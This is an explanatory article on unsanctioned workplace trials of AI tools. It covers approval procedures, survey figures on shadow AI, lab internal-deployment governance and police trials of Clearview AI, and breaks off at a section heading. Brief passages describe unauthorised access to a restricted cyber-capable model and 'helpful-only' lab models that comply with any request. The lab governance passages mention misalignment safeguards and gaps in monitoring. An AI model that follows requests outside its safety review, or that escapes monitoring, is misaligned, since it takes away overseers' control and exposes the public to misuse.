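# Unsanctioned trials of AI tools inside organisations, and how they are detected

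## What is an unsanctioned trial, and what review is it meant to pass?

An unsanctioned trial occurs when someone tries out an AI tool for work without the approval their organisation's rules require. A detective who runs a suspect's photograph through a face-matching website on a free account is conducting one if the police force requires sign-off first. So is a ministry analyst who pastes a confidential briefing into a chatbot to see how good the summary is.

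A trial is unsanctioned when it lacks the approval the organisation requires, regardless of harm or intent, so the same act can be allowed in one office and a breach in another. For example, the Australian Government's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* lets staff enter information classified OFFICIAL, the label for routine government business, into public chatbots, subject to their agency's policy, which may be stricter. Where an organisation has no rule, a trial cannot be unsanctioned in this sense, though it may still break privacy law.

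Unsanctioned AI trials overlap with shadow IT, an older term for hardware, software or online services that staff use for work without the knowledge or approval of the organisation's IT function. *Shadow IT*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, includes in the category personal cloud storage and the unmanaged cloud accounts that developers use as test environments. The agency considers malice rare. It calls shadow IT an "unmanaged risk" because an organisation that does not know about a tool cannot tell whether the danger is nil or critical.

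Shadow AI is shadow IT in which the unapproved tool is an AI system. The NCSC used the term that way in a September 2026 blog post, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. Shadow AI and unsanctioned trials only partly overlap. Much shadow AI has become a daily habit and is no longer a trial, while some unsanctioned trials involve software that the IT department knows about and pays for.

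### Three forms

In the simplest kind of unsanctioned trial, nobody with authority has looked at the tool. In *Trial or adoption of new policing technology* (2024), New Zealand Police anticipate that a supplier, or a colleague from an overseas agency, may offer an officer the chance to test something new, probably with good intentions. The force treats any trial without the necessary approvals as unauthorised.

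A scope breach is the use of an approved tool for a purpose, or with data, that the approval does not cover. IDM reported in *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* that at Australia's Department of Finance, the classification of the data, not the task, determines which tools staff may use. Staff may use public chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini only with unofficial and non-sensitive official information, so whether an employee may ask ChatGPT to tidy a paragraph depends on the information in that paragraph.

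The scope can also change without any decision by staff. The Australian Government notes in *Managing access to public generative AI tools* that suppliers build AI functions into software an organisation already owns, often without explicitly telling users. New Zealand Police therefore require approval when a vendor's update adds a significant new policing capability, as they do when officers want to use an existing tool for a new purpose.

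A trial of a restricted model is unsanctioned when it lacks the developer's permission. A restricted model is one that its developer has not released, or offers only to vetted users, because of what it can do. Bloomberg, in *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic says can enable dangerous cyberattacks, on the day the company announced a plan to offer it to a limited number of companies for testing. They got in partly because one of them was a third-party contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The case stretches the definition, since forum members playing with a model are not obviously at work, but the contractor's role makes it relevant here.

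An approved pilot is one where someone with the authority to do so agreed beforehand to the tool, the data and the purpose. An unsanctioned trial lacks that agreement, though it can look identical to the person using the tool. Using a free account may be entirely proper, since the Australian Government's *Tools* sets out plans to give public servants general-purpose AI tools at no cost.

Theft of a model is a separate matter. A thief copies the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and can then run it beyond the developer's reach. An unauthorised user of a hosted model still sends requests to machines the developer controls, and the developer can cut the connection. Ordinary personal use, such as planning a holiday with a chatbot, falls outside the subject until the user brings work into the conversation, which happens easily. ITPro, in *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*,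 quotes the NCSC as saying that people may find it natural to stick with the AI service they know from private life.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a New Zealand detective gets an email from a software company offering two months' free use of a program that transcribes interviews and drafts a summary. Under New Zealand Police rules, the detective should first go to a manager or supervisor, who has to judge whether the idea is worth pursuing. This step depends on the detective choosing to mention the email.

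If the answer is yes, the officer who will own the project fills in an initial assessment form in consultation with the Technology Assurance Team, which handles such proposals. They use the form to decide whether the policy applies. The policy doesn't cover routine upgrades, security patches, or tools that neither affect the police's dealings with the public nor gather new or better data about the public. It would almost certainly cover an interview transcriber, and when in doubt the force assumes that the policy applies. Proposals that the policy doesn't cover must still go on the central record.

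The next step is a short written proposal. The team checks whether the idea is ready to assess, whether the product relies substantially on an algorithm, and whether the case needs other expertise, for instance on a Māori perspective. A working group discusses the proposal, and the team then writes a risk assessment against ten principles. One is lawfulness, which includes whether the police may handle interview recordings in this way at all. Others include necessity, fairness, proportionality, and whether there is good reason to believe the product will do what the police need.

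Security and privacy specialists join at this stage if needed. The security assessment covers risks to data and systems. For an online transcription service, that means where the recordings go and who could access them. The privacy impact assessment is a written analysis, done before a project starts, of how the project will affect people's personal information.

Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, has spelled out what should start a privacy impact assessment. OAIC (2020) advises Australian agencies to run a quick "threshold assessment" whenever a project involves new or changed ways of handling personal information, and counts the introduction of AI among such projects. The form screens for warning signs:

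- large amounts of personal information, or sensitive information
- disclosure outside the agency
- profiling, or automated decisions
- collection without notice or consent

A single yes on the threshold form makes a full assessment likely. The form does not measure the risk, and a yes does not stop the project. The detective's transcriber would get at least one yes, because it would send recorded interviews to an outside company.

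Two senior bodies then decide. The Security and Privacy Reference Group approves the proposal or turns it down. If it approves, an executive acting for the Organisational Culture Governance Group decides whether to endorse the approval, and may attach conditions such as a narrower use. New Zealand Police expect most proposals to take about four weeks from receipt to decision. The approval covers only a trial with fixed terms and an evaluation plan. If the detectives want to keep the program after the trial, they have to apply again.

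Purchasing needs separate approval. The two senior bodies don't release money, so the project's owner still needs financial authorisation and, for a full rollout, perhaps a business case and a procurement process. Because spending triggers this step, the finance office may have nothing to review when a tool is offered free for two months.

Australian federal agencies have a further, AI-specific duty to assess the risk of every AI use case at the design stage, according to APS Academy, a training body for the Australian public service. Use cases within the policy's scope also need an accountable owner and an entry in an internal register, which agencies send to the Digital Transformation Agency every six months. Such a register is an AI use inventory, a list of the AI systems an organisation uses or is testing.

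### Review inside an AI laboratory

A laboratory reviews its own product, and its safety reviewers worry mostly about what a model could do if misused or on its own. They often have to detect internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it in nearly the same way, as making a system available exclusively within the developing organisation.

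Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, count a model as internally deployed if staff use it for privileged work, such as AI research or generating training data, even when the public can use the same model. By that definition, an engineer who uses a released chatbot to work on the company's training pipeline has deployed it internally, with no launch to alert anyone. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on the governance of internal deployment, found that in most cases the companies' own use of "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release.

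A team at OpenAI might want to use a new model for its own security work. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test models against capability thresholds in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

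The test result and the planned use together determine which safeguards apply. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in cybersecurity needs protection against misuse before it goes to outsiders, and protection against misalignment (the model itself acting on the wrong aims) before "large-scale internal deployment". At the "Critical" threshold, safeguards apply even during development. A few engineers trying a High model for an afternoon are arguably not a large-scale deployment, so the misalignment safeguards might not apply, but the framework's security controls still would. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, covers internal deployment only "in some cases".

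OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company's monitoring had not covered every training run and every use of a model with tools. After staff concluded on 7 August that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI extended monitoring to all use of that model with tools.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, and the officer also reviews major contracts. The company's periodic Risk Reports must cover an internal model only if it poses certain risks well beyond those of models in earlier reports. Any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research meets this test. When such a model comes into use between reports, Anthropic gives itself 30 days from recognising the higher risk to publish an analysis, so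 the model can be in use before the analysis is published.

Outside checks are weak. California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, but Kwon and Casper point out that lawmakers did not define "extensively", one of the words that determine when the law applies. They add that regulators have no independent way to learn which internal systems exist.

### What starts a review, and what does not

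Almost every step in the police example starts only when a person mentions an offer, files a form or asks for money. An employee who opens a free account with an email address and a password does none of these, so the supervisor hears nothing, the privacy officer has no project to screen, and the purchasing office sees no invoice. Signing up takes a few minutes, whereas the New Zealand procedure allows four weeks. The main exception is technical controls such as data-loss prevention software, which inspects outgoing text and files and flags or blocks sensitive material whether or not anybody has filled in a form.

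Legal duties also apply to trials that have no paperwork. Australian agencies must carry out a privacy impact assessment for every high-risk project, and OAIC (2021) found the Australian Federal Police in breach after staff took up free trials of Clearview AI, a facial recognition tool, without one. But such assessments happen only if someone notices that there is a project.

Approval can also be genuine but insufficient. Under the New Zealand rules, a supervisor cannot authorise a trial, even by replying "go ahead". The senior groups judge only whether a proposal is justified and fits privacy, security, legal and ethical principles, and New Zealand Police state that these groups' approval does not replace financial authorisation or any other policy. Officers with only some of the required approvals may sincerely believe that they have them all. Laboratories can have the same problem. Microsoft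 tested GPT-4 in India before the safety board it shared with OpenAI had approved the test.

### What is at stake

The most immediate loss is control over data. A consumer AI service may store what staff send it or use it to improve the product unless specific privacy controls are in place, according to ITPro's report on the NCSC's guidance. AI agents, programs that take actions on a user's behalf, increase the risk. An attacker who exploits a flaw in an agent gains the data and privileges it legitimately held, the NCSC warned in a post covered by Infosecurity Magazine.

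Unsanctioned trials also produce untested output. A sanctioned trial has an evaluation plan so that somebody checks whether the product works before officers rely on it. Without a plan, there is little difference between testing a tool and using it. If a detective tries the summariser on a real interview, the summary may go into the case file with any errors or omissions, and a colleague who picks up the file may not know where it came from.

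Thomson Reuters warns that shadow AI in government makes it considerably harder to establish afterwards who acted and on what grounds. The tenth New Zealand principle is that the public should be able to learn about a technology and how to challenge a bad outcome, but people cannot challenge a tool that appears in no record.

With restricted models, the danger is the capability itself. Under OpenAI's framework, a model can be rated High if it can automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Versions inside a laboratory may also have fewer safeguards than public ones. Kwon and Casper note that companies often keep "helpful-only" models for research, built to comply with any request. Someone who tries such a model without permission has bypassed the safety body's review, and the model will not refuse requests that a released version would.

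## How common is unapproved AI use at work, and why do staff turn to it?

Most estimates of unapproved AI use come from surveys of employees, who are often the only people who know about it. In 2025 and 2026, these surveys put the share of employees using unapproved AI at anywhere from about a fifth to nearly three-fifths. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the surveyors counted and whom they asked. Most of the surveyors also sell products or advice to companies worried about unapproved use. Network logs are another way to measure it, but they also miss some of it.

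### The surveys

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), probably the most independent survey, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. A University of Melbourne team ran the study, and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, helped pay for it. About 58% of employees said they regularly and intentionally used AI at work. The researchers reported in Startup Daily that 44% had used AI at work in ways that broke their employer's policies, and that 48% had uploaded sensitive company or customer information to public AI tools.

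HR Grapevine (2025) described all 48,000 respondents as workers, but the study also covered students and the wider public. The misuse percentages appear to refer only to employees who use AI. If so, the share of all employees who misuse it is lower.

Technology companies produced most of the other figures. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* covers a survey by Lenovo, which sells computers and workplace IT services. IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) covers a survey by BlackFog, which sells software that stops data from leaving a company. TrustedTech, a reseller of Microsoft cloud services, published its results in *Bosses Using Banned AI Are the Biggest Threat to Workplace Data Security*. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports a poll by Cybernews, a security news site. The Cybernews press release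 quoted a product chief at the AI software firm nexos.ai on companies' need for "secure, approved tools". The market research firm IDC published its figures in *Shadow AI* (2025).

| Survey | Who answered, and when | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne and KPMG | Employees among 48,000 people in 47 countries; published 2025 | 44% have used AI in ways that go against policy | Startup Daily |
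| Lenovo | 6,000 full-time employees of organisations with at least 1,000 workers, 12 countries; December 2025 and January 2026 | One-fifth to one-third use AI outside the IT department's oversight | HRD |
| TrustedTech | 2,001 employees, half in the UK and half in the US; 19–24 March 2026 | 48% use unapproved AI tools | TrustedTech |
| BlackFog | 2,000 employees of companies with more than 500 staff, UK and US; published January 2026 | 49% use AI tools their employer has not approved | IT Brief New Zealand |
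| Cybernews | Over 1,000 US employees; 2025 | 59% use AI tools their company has not formally approved | Journal of Accountancy |
| IDC | Employees in Europe, the Middle East and Africa; April 2025 | 39% use free AI tools at work, 17% use tools they pay for themselves | IDC |

### What the figures count

IDC's 39% counts free tools, which employers do not always forbid. An Australian public servant who uses a free chatbot within the government's rules would still count as using a free tool. Lenovo's range covers use outside IT oversight, which could include tools that a company permits but does not monitor.

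Cybernews used the broadest definition, counting any tool that the employer had not formally approved. Only 10% of its respondents said their company strictly prohibited such tools. Another 23% said there was no official policy, 16% did not know whether there was one, and 16% said their company actively encouraged shadow AI. The 59% therefore very probably includes people who broke no rule.

The Melbourne question comes closest to measuring unapproved use, because it concerns breaches of policy. But it covers any breach, including misuse of an approved tool, and it misses people who do not know they are breaking a rule. There may be many such people, since only two in five employees told Gillespie and colleagues that their organisation had a policy on generative AI, which produces text or images.

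BlackFog's results suggest that some unapproved AI use involves tools that employers have approved. While 49% of respondents used unapproved tools, 51% had connected AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval. At least a few must therefore have connected an approved tool in an unapproved way, which is a scope breach. A third of respondents (34%) also used free versions of AI tools that their company had approved. These employees could honestly say that the tool is approved, even if the company approved only the paid version and its privacy terms.

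The headline figures do not separate trials from regular use either. Someone who once pasted a memo into a chatbot to try it out may count the same as someone who uses one every morning.

Another problem with TrustedTech's 48% is that the company split its sample evenly between senior decision-makers and the staff below them, while few employers have equal numbers of each. It found unapproved use among 65% of the senior group and 31% of the others, which averages to 48%. In a company where one employee in ten was a senior decision-maker, the same rates would give about 34%.

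Unreliable figures were common in this field before AI. Haag and Eckhardt (2017), in a journal article titled *Shadow IT*, wrote that 80% of end users and 90% of functional managers used unapproved technology, citing a trade magazine. Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019), in *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT*, repeated the 80% figure and credited it to a member of their own team, though their reference list leads back to the same magazine article. A later review, *Shadow IT Transformation in the Post Pandemic Digital Workplace*, put adoption at 41% in 2022 and cited projections that it could reach 75% by 2027. If 80% was right for 2016, adoption in 2027 would still be lower than in 2016, even after the projected rise.

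A cautious estimate is that somewhere between a fifth and a half of employees at large companies use AI in ways their employer has not approved, and that a smaller share knowingly break a rule. None of the headline figures is specific to public servants. BlackFog sampled only companies, and Lenovo only large organisations. Police forces and ministries often have stricter written rules than ordinary firms, which could make unapproved use rarer or mean that more of it breaks a rule.

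### Use by senior staff

Several surveys suggest that unapproved AI use is most common among senior leaders. TrustedTech found it among 73% of C-suite executives, and in the Cybernews poll, 93% of executives and senior managers said they used unapproved tools. BlackFog asked about attitudes and found that 69% of respondents at president or C-suite level believed speed mattered more than privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff.

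The agreement between these surveys is some evidence, but all three sponsors had a commercial interest in alarming results. The surveys also rely on people's descriptions of their own seniority, and a poll of about a thousand employees can't include many top executives. Part of the gap may reflect how much people use AI, since an executive who uses it all day has more chances to use an unapproved tool than a clerk who rarely does.

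TrustedTech's figures also don't fully fit its claim that unapproved use rises "almost perfectly with seniority". It reports 36% for entry-level employees but 31% for everyone below the decision-makers, so some group between those two levels must use unapproved tools less than entry-level employees do.

Seniority also makes unapproved use harder to define. A chief executive with the power to approve a tool may think that using it counts as approval. Under rules like those of New Zealand Police, that would not count, because the tool would still not have been through the privacy and security assessments.

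The executives seem to behave this way despite knowing about the problem. Among TrustedTech's decision-makers, 56% said they were concerned about shadow AI in their organisation, compared with 31% of staff below them, and 42% of the decision-makers believed their employer monitored their use of AI tools. TrustedTech also says that executives put draft board papers and research on possible mergers into consumer tools, but gives no survey figure for this.

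If senior staff really are the heaviest users, the first step of the approval procedures described earlier is weak, because a supervisor who relies on unapproved tools may not think an officer's idea needs reporting.

### Concealment

Gillespie and colleagues report that more than half of employees (57%, according to HR Grapevine) avoid revealing when they use AI and present its output as their own. Employees who hide their AI use are not necessarily breaking company rules. They may be using the company's approved assistant as intended and keeping quiet for fear of looking lazy. In TrustedTech's survey, 24% of all employees said they had cut back their use of AI at work because of what colleagues or managers might think.

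Cybernews found that 57% of employees who used unapproved tools said their direct manager knew about it and supported it. BlackFog found that 21% of employees expected their employer to "turn a blind eye" as long as the work was done on time.

These results are compatible if people hide their AI use from some colleagues and not from others. A team leader may know about a transcription tool and be happy with it, while the security and privacy offices have never heard of it. Haag and Eckhardt allow for this by dividing shadow IT into overt and covert use. They note that IT managers may ignore overt use when the drawbacks of forcing everyone onto the official system would outweigh the benefits. Klotz and colleagues instead treat shadow IT as covert by definition, and use "business-managed IT" for systems that a department runs openly and in agreement with the IT organisation.

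Some people say they avoid approved tools partly because they do not want to be watched. The decision-makers TrustedTech surveyed most often cited limited access to approved tools (29%) and the greater efficiency of unapproved ones (28%). Slightly fewer were worried that the organisation would see how often they used AI (24%), that heavy use would raise doubts about their abilities (23%), or that their manager would monitor them (23%). Lenovo found that 17% of workers doubted that employer-provided AI tools protected their privacy and personal data. An approved tool that logs every query under the user's name can therefore make an unlogged one more attractive.

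AI may also replace some of the conversations through which colleagues would otherwise find out about unapproved use. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that half of employees choose to use AI tools instead of collaborating with peers or supervisors. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to check a calculation does not have to show a colleague how they did it.

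### Why staff go around the official route

Researchers were studying the causes of shadow IT long before chatbots existed. Klotz and colleagues reviewed 107 journal articles and conference papers from 2000 to 2018 and recorded the causes each one named. The most common were shortcomings in the official systems and a poor fit between the IT department and the staff it serves, each named in 41% of the papers. Employees' ambition and the example of their peers appeared in 30%, and slow IT departments in 21%. Only 12% mentioned missing or weak restrictions.

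One cause the review identifies is that some organisations demand extensive documentation even for small pilot projects, which gives staff a reason to start them without telling anyone.

The percentages show how often researchers mentioned a cause, which may differ from how often it is the actual cause. Of the 107 papers, 63 were qualitative, mostly case studies and interviews, and 22 contained no new data. Another review of 107 papers, *Shadow IT and Business-Managed IT*, found that 55 of them drew on no established theory. The literature also describes a time when staff often needed some skill to go around the IT department, for example to build a database or a spreadsheet full of macros. IDC observes that a chatbot requires only a browser and a prompt.

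*Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) describes the steps by which a person gets from an obstacle to a workaround. Suppose a detective has forty hours of recorded interviews and an approaching court date, but the official transcription service is slow. The detective sees a need for another way and searches for options, which depend on what the detective happens to know about. The detective then weighs each option's benefits against its costs and risks, including the chance that a monitoring system will detect it, and may consider whether it is ethical. If an option seems worth it, the detective goes ahead. The consequences may be local, such as a finished transcript, or may affect people elsewhere who rely on that transcript.

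Alter built this account from published examples and did not test it. Case studies by Röder, Wiesche and Schermann in *A Situational Perspective on Workarounds in IT-enabled business processes* (2014) give it some support, because they describe employees weighing risks and benefits. But Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk showed in *Conceptualizing Workarounds* (2019) that researchers have used the word "workaround" for different kinds of behaviour, and they therefore questioned whether some of the theoretical findings hold.

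The theory also leaves out an important kind of unsanctioned trial, because Alter's definition covers only improvisation meant to get past an obstacle. An officer who tries a face-matching tool out of curiosity, or because a supplier offered a free account, has no obstacle to overcome. Haag and Eckhardt make a similar point about shadow IT in general. People may use WhatsApp for team messages because their colleagues press them to, even when the official system works well enough.

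Surveys of AI users give some support to the idea that staff turn to unapproved tools because their employers don't meet their needs. Lenovo found that 22% of employees who use AI get no AI tools from their employer. In the Cybernews poll, 52% said their employer provided approved tools, but only 33% said those tools fully met their needs. BlackFog found that 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company offered no approved option.

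Pressure also plays a part. Half of the employees surveyed by Gillespie and colleagues felt they would be left behind if they did not use AI, and 60% of BlackFog's respondents agreed that unsanctioned tools were worth the security risk if they helped people work faster or meet deadlines. IDC argues that many employees use AI secretly to protect their jobs, because they see companies cutting staff while praising AI. That is plausible, but IDC's survey figures cover which tools people use, not whether they fear redundancy.

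### The excuses people give themselves

Neutralisation is criminologists' term for the excuses people use to justify a wrong act to themselves. Siponen and Vance (2010), in *Neutralization*, applied the idea to breaches of security rules at work. They asked Finnish security specialists which breaches were most common, and 54 replied. They then wrote three short stories about managers who break a rule. In one, Pekka copies a customer database with credit card numbers to an unencrypted USB drive before a business trip, expecting to save the company time and money.

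Participants estimated how likely they were to do the same and rated their agreement with a list of excuses. Siponen and Vance grouped the excuses into six types and measured the correlation between agreement with each type and the intention to break the rule, where 1 would mean the two moved together perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated.

| Type of excuse | Example, shortened | Correlation with intention |
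|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to something higher | It is all right in order to get a job done | 0.66 |
| Necessity | It is all right under a tight deadline | 0.57 |
| Credit in the bank | My hard work makes up for an occasional breach | 0.55 |
| No harm | It is OK if no damage is done | 0.53 |
| Fault of the rule | It is less wrong if the rule takes too long to follow | 0.45 |
| No responsibility | It is OK if you aren't sure what the policy is | 0.34 |

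People who expected formal punishment were somewhat less inclined to break the rule (a correlation of −0.28). This link was weaker than the link for any of the excuses.

Getting the job done, the strongest excuse in the study, is also the most familiar defence of an unapproved AI tool. But the study is weaker evidence than it looks from the numbers. The same people rated the excuses and predicted their own behaviour in a single questionnaire, and someone who thinks it fine to break a rule to finish a job will naturally expect to do so. All three stories also favoured that excuse, because the character in each expects the breach to save the company time. And the study measured people's intentions in response to a story rather than their actual behaviour.

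Vance, Siponen and Straub (2020), in *Effects of Sanctions, Moral Beliefs, and Neutralization on Information Security Policy Violations*, repeated the exercise with 615 employees of one multinational in 48 countries. They wrote six new stories with the company's information security manager and gave each participant one at random. In their statistical model, neither formal punishment nor the disapproval of others significantly affected people's intention to break the rules. Excuses increased that intention, with a coefficient of 0.20. Believing the act was wrong reduced it and had the largest effect, at −0.47.

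Vance and colleagues' study included a small experiment in which some of the stories, chosen at random, stated that the character knew the act broke company policy. This made no significant difference to what participants said they would do. But research cited by Klotz and colleagues found that 80% of employees who violated IT standards did not know they were doing so. Training staff in the rules may therefore be necessary, but the experiment suggests that it will not be enough for someone who sees nothing wrong with the act.

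None of the stories in either study involved AI or unapproved software. The later study's six stories included sharing passwords, failing to report a virus and letting children play on a work laptop. Only about 12% of the employees who may have seen the invitation took part, although early and late respondents gave similar answers. Vestman (2020), in a thesis that Siponen supervised, found contrary evidence and concluded that employees do not necessarily use these excuses to justify their security breaches.

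### Hazard or useful experiment?

Security specialists tend to see shadow IT as a danger to remove, while many organisational researchers see it as a source of ideas and a sign that official tools are failing. Klotz and colleagues found that productivity gains and security risks each appeared in 33% of the papers they reviewed. Views also differ by job. In one study they cite, all ten IT managers interviewed raised security threats, but only four of the ten business managers were concerned about them.

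Those who see a hazard can point most directly to what employees admit to sharing. BlackFog found that a third of employees had put research or data sets into unsanctioned AI tools, more than a quarter had shared employee data such as names or pay, and 23% had shared financial statements or sales data. In the Cybernews poll, three-quarters of those using unapproved tools had shared possibly sensitive information. Journal of Accountancy cites an IBM report that links shadow AI to data breaches costing $670,000 more on average. That link may partly reflect generally weak security, since a company that cannot track its AI tools may also be slow to notice a break-in.

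Errors are a second danger. Two in three employees told Gillespie and colleagues that they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. These answers show how little checking happens without a formal evaluation, but they cover approved tools too, so they do not show that unapproved ones cause more mistakes.

The argument that unapproved tools and workarounds are useful relies mostly on examples. Klotz and colleagues describe a web platform that employees built without approval to combine construction drawings, scheduling and price calculations for sales staff and engineers. Alter describes an international hotel chain that limited email attachments to a few megabytes and blocked social networks, although its marketing staff needed to send larger files and use these sites to reach customers. Employees secretly used the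 guests' faster network instead. Alter also cites a large study of local government leaders, which found workarounds to be "an essential component of local policy implementation".

AI users also report benefits. According to TrustedTech, 54% estimate that they save three or more hours a week, though this figure includes people who use approved tools. *Shadow IT Transformation in the Post Pandemic Digital Workplace* draws on similar evidence to argue that organisations should manage and use shadow IT instead of trying to eliminate it.

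Unmet need does not explain all unapproved use, however. Klotz and colleagues cite a study by Haag and others in which people who used a shadow system found the mandatory system just as useful as people who did not. Haag and others doubted that improving the official system would stop unapproved use. The Melbourne figures suggest the same. About 70% of employees relied on free public AI tools and 42% on tools from their employer, which adds up to more than 100%, so some must use both. Approved alternatives are therefore only a partial remedy.

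A safeguard that is working as intended can also look like an unmet need to staff. Alter describes nursing homes whose ordering software blocked excessive doses of medication. Staff got around the block by entering several smaller doses, though they could have discussed the order with the pharmacist or doctor. They saw the software as an obstacle to finishing a task, much as the hotel employees saw their slow network, but the dose limit protected patients, while the hotel's limit served little purpose for the people it slowed down. Privacy and security reviews can be either kind of obstacle, and someone in a hurry is badly placed to tell which.

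The two camps also disagree about bans. Haag and Eckhardt propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that blocking shadow IT will push it into secrecy, since people who already find the official tools a hindrance will face a bigger one. IDC asserts this as fact and claims that no organisation can stop shadow AI by banning it. In TrustedTech's survey, 37% of decision-makers and 19% of staff below them said that neither a workplace ban on AI tools nor the threat of discipline would make them stop. If people act as they predict, a ban would deter most of them, but it would work least well on the senior staff who hold the most sensitive information.

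There is fairly good evidence that staff need better tools, and good evidence that unapproved tools expose data. Staff need is a reason to review a tool quickly, but it does not make the tool safe to try on real records before the review. The argument for tolerance is weakest in policing and government, where the officer saves time but a suspect or a member of the public bears much of the risk. Even Klotz and colleagues, who think a complete ban is generally unreasonable, accept that strict prohibition may suit critical processes and highly regulated organisations.

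Trials that begin as stopgaps can also be hard to end. Alter cites a factory where engineers installed a temporary manual fix while they sorted out problems with a new grinding machine. The fix was inefficient, but operators soon depended on it and stopped the engineers from removing it. The factory never made full use of the new machine's capabilities.

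## How did police officers come to test Clearview AI without their leaders knowing?

Around the end of 2019, police officers in at least six countries tried Clearview AI, a facial recognition tool, and many of their chiefs first heard about the trials from journalists. Employee surveys roughly measure how often staff use unapproved tools, but they give little detail about how a particular trial starts. The Clearview trials are much better documented because privacy regulators and a police watchdog examined several of them, and reporters obtained internal emails and what appeared to be the company's own usage data.

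### A free search engine for faces

Clearview AI, a New York company, built a database of about three billion photographs by copying them from Facebook, Instagram and other websites without the consent of the people in them. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's report *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021), an officer uploads a picture of a face, and the software converts its features into a mathematical description. The software then searches the database for similar faces and displays the likely matches, each with a link to the web page the photograph came from. The police therefore give a private company a picture of someone's face and collect photographs of other people, most of whom have nothing to do with the case.

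Clearview bypassed the offices that would normally review such a tool by offering free trials directly to individual employees, who it hoped would persuade their departments to buy the paid version. BuzzFeed News, which published a large investigation in April 2021, compared this approach to the methods of Slack and Dropbox. Officers did not have to sign a contract. In a November 2019 email to police in Lakeland, Florida, the company promised "No strings attached" and an installation time of one minute. Most trials allowed unlimited searches for 30 days, and the company encouraged officers to practise on friends and family.

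Officers also recommended the tool to each other. A crime analyst in Leawood, Kansas, tried it on a peer's advice and then found that a detective in the same department was already using it.

Clearview claimed in marketing emails that its software was "100% accurate across all demographic groups", but no independent tester had confirmed this. When a person with access to the app ran computer-generated faces through it for BuzzFeed News, two of the searches returned photographs of real people.

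After March 2020, Clearview began to require a superior's approval for sign-ups. This was easy to get around because, according to Reason (2021), applicants only had to say that their supervisor had authorised the request.

### Australia: a trial the press office denied

The Australian Centre to Counter Child Exploitation, which the Australian Federal Police lead, tried Clearview from 2 November 2019 to 22 January 2020. Its members had heard that other police agencies had identified people with the tool, according to Davies Collison Cave's *Telecommunications, Media And Technology (TMT) Law Update* (2022). They uploaded photographs of victims, possible persons of interest, an alleged offender, members of the public and police colleagues. iTnews' *Australian Federal Police restricts free software trials after Clearview AI* reported that some of the files came from images circulating on underground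 marketplaces.

It is unclear how much of this was testing and how much was police work. The New Daily's *Documents reveal AFP’s use of controversial facial recognition technology Clearview AI* (2020) describes an internal briefing note that disclosed only one operational use, to locate a suspected victim of imminent sexual assault. The privacy regulator, OAIC, however, concluded that AFP members had in some cases tried to identify victims and persons of interest in active investigations. The briefing note also stated that Clearview had retrieved no Australian's personal information, but an officer had written in December that a mugshot search had found the suspect's Instagram account. Both statements could be true if the suspect was not Australian. Otherwise, whoever wrote the note had probably not heard about the result.

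The officers' emails, released under freedom of information law, show that the app had received little review. In December one officer asked whether information security staff had raised any concerns. A colleague answered that they "haven't even gone down that path yet" and were running the app on a personal phone. That same month Clearview's founder, Hoan Ton-That, appears to have emailed an officer to ask what they thought of the tool. If he did, he knew about the trial weeks before the force's press office.

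On 21 January 2020, a media report quoted a police spokesperson saying the force did not use Clearview. One officer commented in an email, "Maybe someone should tell the media that we are using it!" The centre's coordinator of operations asked in writing who had approved the software and how its security had been checked, and added that "there should be no software used without the appropriate clearance for use". On 22 January, officers received an order to stop using Clearview.

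The force still refused three freedom of information requests on 13 February, saying it had found no information about the company. It confirmed the trial only in April. It said that nobody outside the centre's operational command could see that the trial had begun. That may well explain the spokesperson's mistake, but it is a less convincing explanation for the February refusals, which came three weeks after the order to stop.

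In November 2021, the privacy commissioner, Angelene Falk, issued a determination on the trial, which the legal blog post *Clearview, OAIC and the Federal Police* (2021) quotes at length. Falk found that the force had no logs of who had used the tool, did not know when participants had registered, and in many cases had no record of which image they had uploaded. When the regulator asked how many searches officers had run, the force replied that its access to Clearview was now restricted, so it could not tell. Leaked records show more than 100 searches, according to iTnews' *AFP admits to trialling controversial facial recognition tool Clearview AI*.

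The missing records also make it hard to say how many people took part. In its first account, the force said that Clearview had sent nine invitations and that seven officers had activated the trial and run searches. Falk found that ten members had registered for accounts, so either at least one person signed up without one of the nine invitations or the force's first count was incomplete. The simplest explanation for the gap between seven and ten is that three people registered but never searched. However, Hi-Network's *OAIC determines AFP interfered with privacy of Australians after using Clearview AI* (2021) reports that all ten ran searches, whereas the published extracts from the determination refer only to use by "several" participants.

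### The "limited trial" defence

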